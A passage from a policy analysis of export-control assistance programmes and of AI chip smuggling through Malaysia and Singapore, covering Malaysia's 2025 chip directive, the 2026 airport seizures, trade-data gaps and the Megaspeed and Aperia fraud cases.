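The US and EU programmes often work together. According to a letter in *Domestic Controls* by staff of both programmes, the two helped Moldova pass a strategic trade control law that meets the requirements of both the EU and the resolution. In Vietnam they held the seventh in a series of workshops to draft a law on weapons of mass destruction. The US programme also worked with the Organization of American States on the frameworks of Costa Rica, Mexico and Panama. In Morocco the two programmes train officials to detect illicit shipments, and involve industry and port staff as well as ministries.

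The WCO works with customs services rather than the ministries that write the laws. It first tries to persuade senior managers that customs has a security role as well as its traditional one of collecting revenue. It then trains front-line officers to identify sensitive goods, and some of them to teach others. By late 2024 it had accredited 84 trainers worldwide, fewer than one for every two countries, with 94 more to follow. It also coordinates operations in which customs services in many countries target the same kinds of goods at once.

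Other governments run smaller courses. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that India taught more than 20 officials from nine countries for four days in February 2026. That is two or three people per country, enough to start a licensing office but too few to staff a cargo terminal.

All of this assistance depends on donors. At a UNODA meeting in March 2026, UN bodies and regional coordinators discussed how to share costs in a funding environment they described as increasingly constrained and competitive. UNICRI's journal on the resolution, which published the letter from the US and EU staff, relied on US State Department money and was looking for other contributors. If one large donor cuts its budget, a low-capacity state may lose its trainers, software licences and drafting help in the same year.

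### Laws, workshops and enforcement

Assistance seems to help governments pass laws. Moldova is a fairly clear case, although as a candidate for EU membership it had its own reason to adopt EU rules. Progress is often slower. According to UNODA, six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had export control legislation by March 2026, 22 years after the resolution required it.

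There is much less evidence that assistance changes what happens at the border. The US and EU staff list laws, workshops and partnerships as their achievements. The WCO counts its trainers and describes its joint operations but doesn't report what the trained officers later seized. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism says its project raised the readiness of Tajik border guards, but it published this about two months after the guards received their detectors, which is too early to know whether they use them.

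Training must be useful somewhere, despite the lack of evidence, because an officer who can't recognise a controlled item is unlikely to stop it without luck or a tip. But donors' incentives favour outputs that are easy to count, such as workshops and attendance, over effects that leave no record, such as a smuggler choosing another route. Participants at UNODA's March meeting stressed the need to show measurable results to keep donors' support.

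Even good data on seizures would be hard to interpret. More seizures after a training course could mean better officers, more smuggling or a single tip from a foreign government. Governments that accept training are also probably those that already want to enforce the rules, so comparing them with governments that refuse it would exaggerate its effect. A customs service could measure the effect more reliably by sending its own consignments with false papers through an airport, before the course and a year after it, and recording how many the officers stop.

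Some officials expressed a similar view at a forum that Japan and the Philippines held in Manila in March 2026, with semiconductors and AI among its main themes. They repeatedly said that licensing procedures and control lists are no longer enough to judge whether a system works. They wanted to look at how early an authority identifies risks and how well it applies its own procedures.

### Tying security aid to development aid

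The Stimson Center and the Stanley Foundation tried to give governments a stronger reason to take part. Finlay wrote that much of the world had more urgent problems and met the resolution with a "disinterest bordering on disdain". Two years after the resolution passed, 62 states had not sent a first report. Finlay thought that forcing them to comply would only cause resentment, and that better incentives would achieve more.

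With funding from Finland, the two institutions interviewed officials in six regions about what their governments wanted, then looked for projects that would serve both those wishes and the resolution. For instance, a better customs system can collect more revenue and also screen for sensitive goods. A donor with a security budget could then pay for something the host government already valued and would have a reason to keep running.

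The heads of the two institutions judged the results largely positive in the Americas and Africa, where governments and donors took up the approach. Governments in the Middle East did not adopt it, and the work in Southeast Asia had not gone far enough by 2014 for a full assessment.

These are the sponsors' own judgments of a project they ran for seven years, and are mainly about whether governments welcomed it. The sponsors also credit the project with fuller implementation of the resolution. Africa's scores rose in the 2016 matrices, but the African Union and the Committee were also pushing for fuller implementation at the time. The lack of a result for Southeast Asia is unfortunate because many of the known chip routes pass through the region.

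The approach may also be poorly suited to transit. Countries usually charge no import duty on goods that only pass through, so a customs service gains no revenue by inspecting them and may annoy the airlines and freight firms that use its airport. The argument that better controls pay for themselves is much stronger for imports.

### What a programme for AI chips would need

Such a programme could be far narrower than the 1540 effort, because it would have to cover only a few product families and mainly countries with large air cargo hubs or many data centres. It could use much of the existing training in risk analysis, licensing and legal drafting, but it would need three things that current programmes supply poorly or not at all.

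States need officers who can recognise a server. A radiation detector can't identify one, so an officer has to open the crate, find the part number and know what it means. The cheapest arrangement is probably to teach all cargo officers a few warning signs, such as a vague description on an expensive and heavy electronic shipment, and have them send photographs to a specialist team that is always on call and could serve several countries. The reference material would need updating whenever a maker launches a product or the US changes its thresholds, so a single course would soon be out of date.

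Officers also need access to sales records. A part number shows what a server is, but not whether anyone diverted it. The manufacturer or its distributor may know who first bought the machine and where it was supposed to go. If the records place it in a data centre in one country and the crate is leaving another, the officer has good grounds to hold it. The mismatch doesn't prove diversion, since companies resell equipment legally and labels may be missing or false.

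Most customs services in transit countries have no routine access to these records. Makers would have to answer within hours, because an officer can't hold cargo for weeks on a suspicion, and they would need a legal basis for disclosing their customers' purchases to a foreign government. Freight companies could also help. DHL told UN officials in 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and vendors, including against UN, US and EU sanctions lists. Such checks catch known names but miss companies that smugglers have recently registered.

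Donors are less likely to pay for long-term salaries than for any other need. Keeping one specialist on duty around the clock takes about five people, since a year has 8,760 hours and an employee works perhaps 1,700. A hub that wants two on every shift needs about ten, who would cost $200,000 a year at an assumed $20,000 each. That is half the price of one of the servers that Malaysian customs found in October 2026. Thirty such teams would cost $6 million a year, about half the value of the whole shipment. Salaries in richer hubs would be several times higher, and the estimate leaves out managers, equipment and investigators, but the sums are small compared with the trade.

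Donors avoid paying salaries for understandable reasons. The commitment has no natural end, the host government may cut its own spending in response, and few governments want a foreign state to pay their customs officers. But without lasting posts, the benefits of training are lost as officers leave. If a quarter of the trained officers move to other jobs each year, half will have gone in about two and a half years. Some turnover is deliberate, because customs services rotate staff to limit corruption, and a $12 million cargo can make large bribes worth paying. Training national instructors, as the WCO does, helps replace the people who leave, but the government still has to fund the posts.

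The 1540 Committee is a poor channel for assistance with these controls. A request must relate to the resolution, and China, a permanent member of the Council, could object to any expert proposal that would help to enforce US chip controls against it. The WCO would have a similar problem, since China is also a member. That leaves the United States, the EU and allies such as Japan as providers. The existing US programme deals with weapons of mass destruction and conventional arms, so the US government would have to widen its purpose or set up a new programme.

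A host government would have more reason to accept foreign help to enforce another country's policy, and to keep the officers on after the help ended, if they also worked on drugs, counterfeit goods and weapons. But they would then spend less time looking for servers.

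## Malaysia: from the Khan network's factory to AI chip permits

Malaysia already has most of what the assistance programmes try to build: a strategic trade law, a ministry that issues permits, and customs officers who have found suspect cargo at least twice. It passed the law after an embarrassing nuclear smuggling case and began applying it to AI chips under US pressure. Its record gives a reasonable idea of what a state can stop with a law and some trained staff.

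### The centrifuge factory

In the early 2000s a Malaysian engineering company, Scomi Precision Engineering, made parts for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Its customer was the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, who had run Pakistan's enrichment programme, and the parts were for Libya's secret nuclear programme. The Libyan deal began at 5,000 centrifuges and later grew to 10,000. After the network was exposed in 2003, Malaysian police investigated the factory and published an account in February 2004.

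Salisbury (2018), in *Exploring the use of 'third countries' in proliferation networks*, uses this case, along with Iranian and North Korean activity in Malaysia, to explain why smugglers work through a country that is neither the source of the goods nor their destination. The detour hides the real buyer or seller from manufacturers, licensing officials and intelligence services. Making the goods in the third country is unusual, but the Khan network also did so in Turkey, where a workshop turned European parts into centrifuge motors.

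Very few people at the Malaysian factory knew what the parts were for, so a catch-all control would have bound only those few. A control list applies regardless of what the exporter knows, as long as the list describes the part.

### Why the law took seven years

Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010. The government must have known about its duty under Resolution 1540 by October 2004, when it reported to the 1540 Committee, about six months after the Security Council adopted the resolution.

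The documents that Salisbury cites suggest that concern about exports to Iran through Malaysia grew before the Act. In 2008 and 2009 US prosecutors brought several cases against networks that bought goods for Iran through Malaysia. In September 2009 a trade law blog ran the headline "Malaysia fast becoming a diversion destination for exports to Iran". That November Robert Einhorn, the US special adviser on nonproliferation, met senior officials of Malaysia's trade ministry, central bank and nuclear licensing board. Malaysia passed the Act the next year.

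Judging by this timeline, US pressure over Iran probably did more to produce the law than the Khan scandal did. The Khan case involved one factory and a network that no longer existed, so the government could treat it as closed. The Iranian purchases were still going on, and the US was naming Malaysian companies in court.

Limited capacity is the other possible explanation for why the Act took seven years. It needed a control list, a permit system for transit as well as exports, and cooperation between ministries with little experience of such work. Seven years is also not especially slow, since many UN members took longer or still have no export control law.

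Malaysia was never the main route to Iran, even without the Act. A 2015 study by Stewart and Gillard, which Salisbury cites, looked at 122 cases of Iranian procurement. Three involved Malaysia and two more involved both Malaysia and Singapore, compared with 38 for China and 13 for the United Arab Emirates. Salisbury argues that a country's level of development and the smugglers' personal connections often matter as much as lax regulation. If so, a stricter law will move only some of the trade, because the airport, freight firms and business contacts will still be there.

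### The Act in practice

The Act requires a permit from the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) to export, transship or carry in transit anything on Malaysia's Strategic Items List. Section 12 adds a catch-all control on unlisted items that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

The record since the Act passed in 2010 is mixed. Malaysia says that in 2011 it intercepted a North Korean arms shipment on its way to Thailand. But in 2017 UN investigators reported that North Korea's spy agency was running an arms business from Malaysia.

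Prosecution has depended heavily on the United States. The court cases Salisbury cites against the Iranian networks are American, and they could be slow. US prosecutors indicted the Australian trader David Levick in 2011, but a court in Washington sentenced him only in 2019, after Australia had extradited him. Malaysia did have useful information in its company registry. Leaked US diplomatic cables named ten companies in Malaysia linked to Iranian buying, and only seven were in the registry. An official could have flagged the other three in minutes by looking up the names.

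### The July 2025 directive

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said the US had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). Washington wanted to ensure that servers reached their stated data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship". Zafrul set up a task force with the digital minister. On 14 July the trade ministry (MITI) issued a directive on AI chips that took effect immediately, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025).

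This took less than four months, compared with seven years for the Act. The comparison is uneven because MITI did not need a new law for the directive. It used section 12 of the Act, which lets it regulate items that are not on the Strategic Items List. A state without such a law would have had to pass one first.

According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, an annex to the directive describes the chips by total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and its main category copies the equivalent US one. That category excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as ordinary graphics cards. Anyone who intends to export, transship or carry the listed chips in transit must notify MITI at least 30 days ahead if they know or have reason to suspect that the chips may be used for a "restricted activity". MITI then decides whether to grant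 a permit. The application must include a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's classification of the chip.

The last requirement saves MITI a lot of work, because its officers can ask for proof that the US has already approved the sale instead of judging for themselves whether a buyer in a third country is genuine. But any US mistake then carries over into Malaysia's system. Malaysia also copies the US chip categories, so MITI has to revise its annex whenever the US changes its thresholds.

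The rule is narrower than officials and news reports usually suggest when they describe it as a permit requirement for all high-performance US chips that leave Malaysia. Its text refers to a "restricted activity", which means work on weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or dealings with someone engaged in that work. Baker McKenzie therefore doubts how far the directive affects sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work, which is presumably where most smuggled chips go. In one respect the rule is wider than described, because it is not limited to chips of US origin.

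Malaysian customs takes the broader view. Its officials said both airport shipments in 2026 needed permits. They may be right even on a strict reading, because a chip that matches an entry on the Strategic Items List needs a permit whatever its use. But a smuggler could argue that an unlisted chip bound for a commercial data centre needed no notice. Customs also had a simpler charge to fall back on, because both shipments were falsely declared.

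The narrow trigger may have been politically convenient, because a rule about weapons of mass destruction does not single out China. *Neutrality by Sector*, a Fulcrum commentary on Malaysian foreign policy, contrasts such neutral language, which names no destinations, with Malaysia's later trade agreement with the United States. Articles 5.1 and 5.2 of that agreement require Malaysia to mirror US export controls. *Neutrality by Sector* argues that this requirement contradicts Malaysia's commitments under other trade agreements, including the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific pact.

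### Imports and tenants

The directive applies to chips leaving Malaysia. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that the country does not require a licence to import them. MITI therefore has no licensing file showing who imported which servers and where they were supposed to go, so officers have no record of their own to compare with an outgoing shipment. An import licence would create that record, but someone would have to process the applications and check that the machines stayed where the importer said they would.

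Malaysian rules also do not require data centres to disclose who their customers are. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without moving any chips, so an export permit does not apply.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said in June that it was verifying the report (Fortune, 2025), and later found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced semiconductors (The Straits Times). That finding is compatible with the Journal's story, which did not involve any trade in semiconductors.

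The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) proposed extending the Strategic Trade Act, or passing a new law, to cover AI training on servers and the rental of high-end computers. Operators would have to verify their clients' identities. Officials enforcing this would have to read cloud contracts and trace companies' owners.

For now the main check on customers comes from Nvidia. Teoh reports that it requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and caps their Chinese business at 49 per cent of the services they offer. Industry estimates put the Chinese share of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity at about half. Nvidia's partners are only part of the industry, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that the cap allows a great deal of Chinese use.

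### The two airport seizures

The 72 servers customs officers found at Kuala Lumpur airport on 5 June 2026 were worth 52.9 million ringgit, or about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The 30 they found in October were worth 49.5 million ringgit, or $12.2 million. Both sets of papers described the servers as components, and the June papers also listed Malaysia as a transit destination.

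Officials announced each seizure two or three weeks later and withheld most details, including where the October servers came from and where they were going. The reports of the seizures mention no charges.

The June servers were valued at about $180,000 each and the October servers at about $400,000, so the two shipments contained different machines or similar ones valued very differently.

Customs linked at least five cases to the same syndicate and valued the seizures at more than 100 million ringgit in total, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The June and October shipments alone come to 102.4 million, so either the other cases involved very little hardware or the total is imprecise. Most of what is publicly known concerns the two announced seizures.

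In June, five days after the first find, customs officers seized 4,760 vape cartridges hidden inside computer processor casings, and tests found methamphetamine in the liquid. An officer who opens computer equipment to look for drugs may also find undeclared AI chips, so the case slightly strengthens the argument for giving chip officers wider duties. It doesn't show how officers chose the server crates.

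Another case came to light without help from customs. On 30 November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had used serial numbers to trace AI servers with banned Nvidia chips, reportedly found in Shanghai. It had shipped them to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Star's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026). If the reports about Shanghai are correct, the servers probably left Malaysia after the directive took effect, and nobody stopped them. Gigabyte could identify the buyer because it had kept sales records, and Malaysia lacks such records for imports.

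### A gap in the trade records

Mirror trade data can give some idea of the shipments that officers miss, because every international sale should appear in the customs statistics of both countries. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between them for 2024 and 2025 and found a gap of $3.2 billion, with $3.8 billion recorded by China and $0.6 billion by Malaysia.

The gap is in the direction one would expect from smuggling. Someone who moves controlled chips through Malaysia has a strong reason to hide them from Malaysian officials, who share information with Washington. The buyer in China has much less reason to hide them, because the US rule is not Chinese law and a false declaration could cause trouble with Chinese customs. The chips would then be declared accurately in Chinese records, with no matching entry in Malaysian ones. For example, if a server left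 Malaysia declared as "computer components", Malaysia would count it as a part and China would count it as a server.

There are also several innocent explanations:

- **Transit.** A country's export statistics often leave out goods that only pass through a free trade zone, while the importing country may still list that country as the source. This would create a gap even if every shipment were legal.
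- **Origin.** Importing countries commonly record where goods were made, and exporting countries record where they were sent. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could count as an export to Singapore in one set of books and an import from Malaysia in the other.
- **Classification.** Two honest customs officers can put the same machine under different tariff codes.
- **Valuation and timing.** Import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January. These effects are probably much too small to turn $0.6 billion into $3.8 billion.

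Origin is the most serious of these, because Malaysia does build servers. The market research firm TrendForce (2025), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that Wiwynn began mass-producing server racks in the state of Johor in 2023. Super Micro, an American company, began shipping from new facilities there at the end of 2024, with a capacity of up to 5,000 racks a month. Johor is next to Singapore, so sales through Singapore would be unsurprising.

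Super Micro's factories could account for much of the gap in 2025 if a modest share of their output was ordinary servers that went legally to China through a third country. At an assumed $200,000 a rack, 5,000 racks a month would be worth roughly $12 billion a year. The gap averages $1.6 billion a year, or about 13 per cent of that. The factories could not explain the gap in 2024, when the new facilities had barely opened.

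The price per server would help distinguish between the explanations. Ordinary servers cost a small fraction of the $180,000 to $400,000 at which customs valued each seized server. If Chinese records show a high value per unit, the gap is mostly AI servers, and legal sales become a much less plausible explanation. At the seizure values, $3.2 billion would buy about 8,000 to 18,000 servers, or 11 to 24 a day for two years, which cargo flights could easily carry.

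Malaysia imports enough GPUs, the processors used for AI, to supply such a trade. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) puts these imports at $4.9 billion in 2024 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025. The figures come from Taiwanese official data via a social media post, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, the whole gap equals about 28 per cent of imports in those sixteen months, and a smaller share over the full two years. Even in the worst case, most of the chips probably did not go on to China as recorded server imports.

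The gap could also understate smuggling, because it would miss servers that the Chinese buyer declared as something else and servers that reached China through another country that Chinese customs recorded as the source. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, says its own findings on diverted chips almost certainly understate the true volume. It used six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named explicitly.

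"Consistent with smuggling" therefore seems the right description of Juniewicz's result. The gap is strong evidence that something is wrong with the records and, together with the seizures and the Gigabyte case, fairly good evidence that smuggling explains some of the gap. It is weak evidence for any particular amount of smuggling.

### What share customs catches

The June and October seizures total about $25 million. If the whole gap were smuggling and the trade continued at the same rate in 2026, customs would have caught about $25 million out of $1.6 billion, or about 1.6 per cent.

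Both assumptions are doubtful. The gap is from 2024 and 2025, but the seizures are from 2026. The directive existed for only the last five and a half months of the earlier period, and before then a shipper who made honest declarations may not have needed a Malaysian permit. The directive may also have driven smugglers elsewhere, in which case the true share is higher. The table shows how the result changes with the amount smuggled each year.

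| Smuggled through Malaysia each year | Share seized |
|---|---|
| $1.6 billion (the whole gap) | 1.6% |
| $800 million (half) | 3% |
| $400 million (a quarter) | 6% |
| $160 million (a tenth) | 16% |

The share of shipments that customs seizes affects whether smuggling is profitable. Suppose a smuggler buys hardware for $1 and sells it in China at a markup of *m*, while customs seizes a share *p* of the shipments. The average profit on each dollar spent is (1 − *p*)(1 + *m*) − 1, which is positive as long as *p* is less than *m*/(1 + *m*). To eliminate the profit, customs would have to seize about 9 per cent of the goods at a markup of 10 per cent, and a third at a markup of 50 per cent.

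On these figures, seizures alone would not deter anyone with a large markup, except perhaps in the last row of the table. The calculation leaves out freight, bribes and, most importantly, punishment. A prison sentence or the loss of a freight company's licence could deter smugglers at a much lower seizure rate, so it matters whether the two airport cases lead to convictions. Customs could also use a seizure to find the rest of a syndicate, and one good investigation might stop more shipments than a year of inspections.

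### Data centres and the proposed law

Malaysia has a lot of money at stake in its data centres. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in them since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. Teoh reports that data centres made up 95.8 billion ringgit, or 43.9 per cent, of the investment the government approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4 per cent in 2021.

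Much of this growth relies on Chinese customers. Their use of chips in Malaysia does not count as smuggling, and Epoch AI's wider smuggling estimates exclude it because they cover only hardware that physically moved into China. When Washington tightened its rules in November, The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) described projects that depend on Chinese demand as particularly exposed.

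The government's position shifted within days as allegations spread about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of channelling Nvidia chips to Chinese users. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Two days later he said that if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use". By 13 November his ministry was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country, and it denied having cleared the company. On 19 November the deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would conduct its own review under domestic law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

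The review is difficult because, without import licences, officials must work out from customs declarations and company records what came in, and then find out what is still there.

A proposed law would help with this. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that Johari said on 12 November that the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their use of high-performance chips. Applicants to build a data centre would disclose its operator, its location and the number of GPUs they are bringing in. An inspector could then visit and compare the number on site with the number disclosed. MITI already makes verification visits to data centres, so it has at least some staff for this.

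As described, though, the plan applies to people who are planning to build, so it may miss the data centres that already hold most of the chips. It would also collect the operator's name but not the customers' names, which would help detect missing hardware but reveal little about who uses the rest.

The timing is uncertain too. A month earlier, the economy ministry announced a Digital Infrastructure (Data Center) Bill, which it expects to present to the cabinet in 2027. According to Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026), the bill aims to address concerns about energy and water and ensure that investment benefits the local economy. If the government adds the chip provisions to this bill, they will not become law before 2027.

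Malaysia now has economic reasons both to avoid strict controls and to adopt them. A law that made operators name their customers could drive away Chinese tenants, who use about half of the capacity. But lax controls now do economic harm too, because the US will require licences for advanced chips shipped to Malaysia and four other countries, as The Star's *US to impose new export licence requirements on advanced chips to Malaysia* (2026) reports. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, with delays of up to six months expected. One investment banker said that no lender would finance a company once the US had started investigating it.

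These pressures give the government good reason to do enough to keep American chips coming, but little reason to do more. Counting GPUs fits that aim fairly well, since it addresses Washington's complaint about diverted hardware without driving away operators' customers. Unless the US also makes its licences depend on customer checks, Malaysia will probably start counting chips before it starts checking who rents them.

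## Singapore and Megaspeed: diversion concerns in a high-capacity state

If Malaysian customs catches only a small share of smuggled servers, it may simply have too few trained staff. Neighbouring Singapore is a good test of that explanation because it has a strong customs service and a mature export control law. On 26 February 2025 its police and customs officers raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and seized paper and electronic records, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day, and few low-capacity states could have done the same.

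An article from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) describes Singapore's entry and exit points as relatively well regulated. Officials see much less of what happens inside warehouses, where someone can relabel and reroute goods.

In Singapore's most prominent chip case, US officials suspect the cloud company Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Singapore police began investigating the company in February 2025, and prosecutors there had not charged it by late November 2026.

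### The record by date

Megaspeed buys Nvidia servers and rents out their computing power. It registered in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). It has three subsidiaries in Malaysia and one each in Thailand, Indonesia, Australia and the United States.

Press reports put Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion, which would make it the largest importer in Southeast Asia. C4ADS dates these imports to 2022 to 2025, while *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) gives the same total for 2023 to November 2025. That total is larger than the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade. If an inspector found all of Megaspeed's servers in data centres in Southeast Asia, any smuggling behind that gap would have been done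 by other companies.

Both governments published their accounts in November 2026, Singapore in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) and Washington in the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Together with the press reports they give this sequence:

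| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner |
| 2024 | The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible export control violations |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs opened their own investigation |
| May 2025 | US investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and US agents made an end-use check in Singapore with local police |
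| July 2025 | Singapore asked US authorities for help in obtaining a supplier's cooperation |
| February 2026 | Singapore police found insufficient evidence of false declarations by Megaspeed's former chief executive |
| 23 November 2026 | The US put Megaspeed and six related firms on its trade blacklist |

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. On 12 November it said it had hired a US law firm to count its GPUs and verify its compliance. The count could be valuable evidence, although Megaspeed is paying for it. As of 25 November, no authority had found that Megaspeed broke the rules, according to AsiaOne.

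Megaspeed is suspected of diverting servers to China and of renting servers in Malaysia to Chinese companies, though the rentals would not be smuggling. There is some evidence of rental. A source told Reuters that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, paid Megaspeed and other firms about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing power in Southeast Asia. The source said such prepayments are common in the industry.

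If that explains most of the servers, Megaspeed may have obeyed the export controls while supplying Chinese companies with computing power that Washington didn't want them to have.

The US could act without settling which of these had happened. It added the companies, including Apex, to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion, a much lower bar than a criminal conviction requires. US firms now need a licence to supply them, and the government will probably refuse it. Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous and said that Apex had never diverted controlled chips.

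The blacklisting came 17 months after Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own list, so it probably had little effect on new chip sales. But it could make spare parts harder to get, which would slowly hurt data centres that already have their servers.

### What Singapore law reaches

Singapore does not enforce export controls that another country imposes unilaterally. The Ministry of Home Affairs says it expects companies to take such controls into account, and that it acts when there is evidence of a breach of Singapore law. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated this the day after the blacklisting, saying that Singapore was looking at whether Megaspeed had broken Singapore's laws.

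In practice, Singapore uses fraud law against chip diversion. Server makers that must obey US rules ask buyers who will use the machines. A buyer who lies may have committed fraud against the supplier, which carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro* quotes charge sheets that accuse three men of falsely promising that servers would go only to the authorised recipients. Officials did not say whether US export controls applied to the servers, but the fraud charges do not depend on that.

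The approach has advantages. Singapore, unlike Malaysia, does not have to keep a chip list up to date, and fraud law does not single out China. But the approach only works if the supplier asks the right question and the buyer gives a false answer. It would not catch a company that truthfully said it was buying servers for a data centre in Malaysia and later rented them to a Chinese customer.

Fraud law is also weaker when the supplier may be involved. In March 2026 US authorities arrested three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, for allegedly routing about $2.5 billion of servers to China through a Southeast Asian front company. Super Micro does not face charges. If a supplier's staff knew where its servers were going, a buyer accused of fraud in Singapore could argue that it had deceived nobody.

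### The fraud prosecutions

The Singapore investigation began with an anonymous tip about servers that might contain Nvidia chips and were bound for Malaysia and possibly beyond, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Even a well-staffed customs service may depend on an informant to identify suspect shipments. By February 2025 the police were investigating 22 individuals and companies.

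The main group of accused ran Aperia International, a Singapore company, and two related firms. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) and *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) set out most of the charges:

| Date | Who was charged | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Aperia's chief executive and head of sales, and a Chinese national who controlled another company | False statements to server suppliers |
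| April 2026 | Aperia's chief financial officer | Conspiracy to tell Dell falsely that Aperia would be the end user |
| July 2026 | The same four people and, for the first time, four companies | False statements to Dell, Super Micro or Asus, with money laundering and fraudulent trading charges against some of the four |
| November 2026 | A director of another company, Superphi, and two companies linked to him | Acquiring servers that were the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud |

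Five people and six companies now face charges. The first four people charged had not entered pleas at the start of July, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). The reports up to mid-November mention no verdicts.

In the November charges, prosecutors apply the law more broadly by treating the servers themselves as the benefits of a crime. The director did not make the alleged false promises to the suppliers, but police say he had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were criminal benefits. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison. If the courts accept this approach, Singapore can prosecute a buyer further along the chain who never signed an end-user statement.

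His 41 charges cover 917 servers, about nine times as many as Malaysian customs seized in its two announced airport cases. Investigators working from company records can cover far more hardware than officers opening crates, but they do so after the servers have gone. The alleged false statements began in November 2023, more than a year before the first arrests.

The cases could still deter others if they end in convictions, but Singapore has not yet obtained any. Police have barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, which Aperia's chief executive allegedly bought partly with S$38 million in criminal proceeds.

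### Why the Megaspeed case was harder

The Aperia charges suggest how a case can succeed with mostly local evidence. Prosecutors say Aperia promised to be the end user, then passed hundreds of servers to two other companies. Emails, invoices and bank records held in Singapore could show both the promise and the resale, so where the servers finally went might not matter to the case.

In the Megaspeed case, companies under investigation had bought servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without the machines entering the Singapore market. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, contrary to what the companies had declared in Singapore. Inspecting every crate as it left Singapore would not have shown this, because the servers were going to Malaysia, as the papers said.

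The June 2025 end-use check had a similar limit. US agents visited Megaspeed in Singapore and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. They could question managers there and ask for documents, but could not count servers that had gone to Malaysia.

Police took Huang's passport that day because she did not live in Singapore. In February 2026, after consulting the state's lawyers, they concluded that there was not enough evidence that she had committed offences over the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They gave her a stern warning and returned her passport, and the authorities barred her from coming back. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

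Insufficient evidence may mean that the police could not get the records they needed, or that no offence took place. The public record doesn't show which, and Megaspeed's denial is consistent with both.

Lack of will may explain part of Singapore's difficulty. Its parliament could pass a chip permit rule, as Malaysia's ministry did, the government has chosen not to enforce US licences, and a hub for Chinese firms has commercial reasons to avoid taking sides. But the government raided 22 locations and froze a S$55 million house, so it is clearly willing to punish lying under its own laws. Even with a permit rule, the police would not have known where the servers went after Malaysia.

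### Who owned Megaspeed

Company records were of limited help in establishing who controlled Megaspeed. Ownership passed to Huang Le Limited in March 2023 and to the newly formed Swiftdata that November. According to Liang, Huang was a director only between those dates. Yet the Ministry of Home Affairs says she was chief executive, chairperson and one of the key controllers while police were investigating in 2025.

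The records now list the same Singaporean as sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata. His whereabouts are unclear, although he signed the company's statement about the law firm. A reporter who visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found an interior design firm there.

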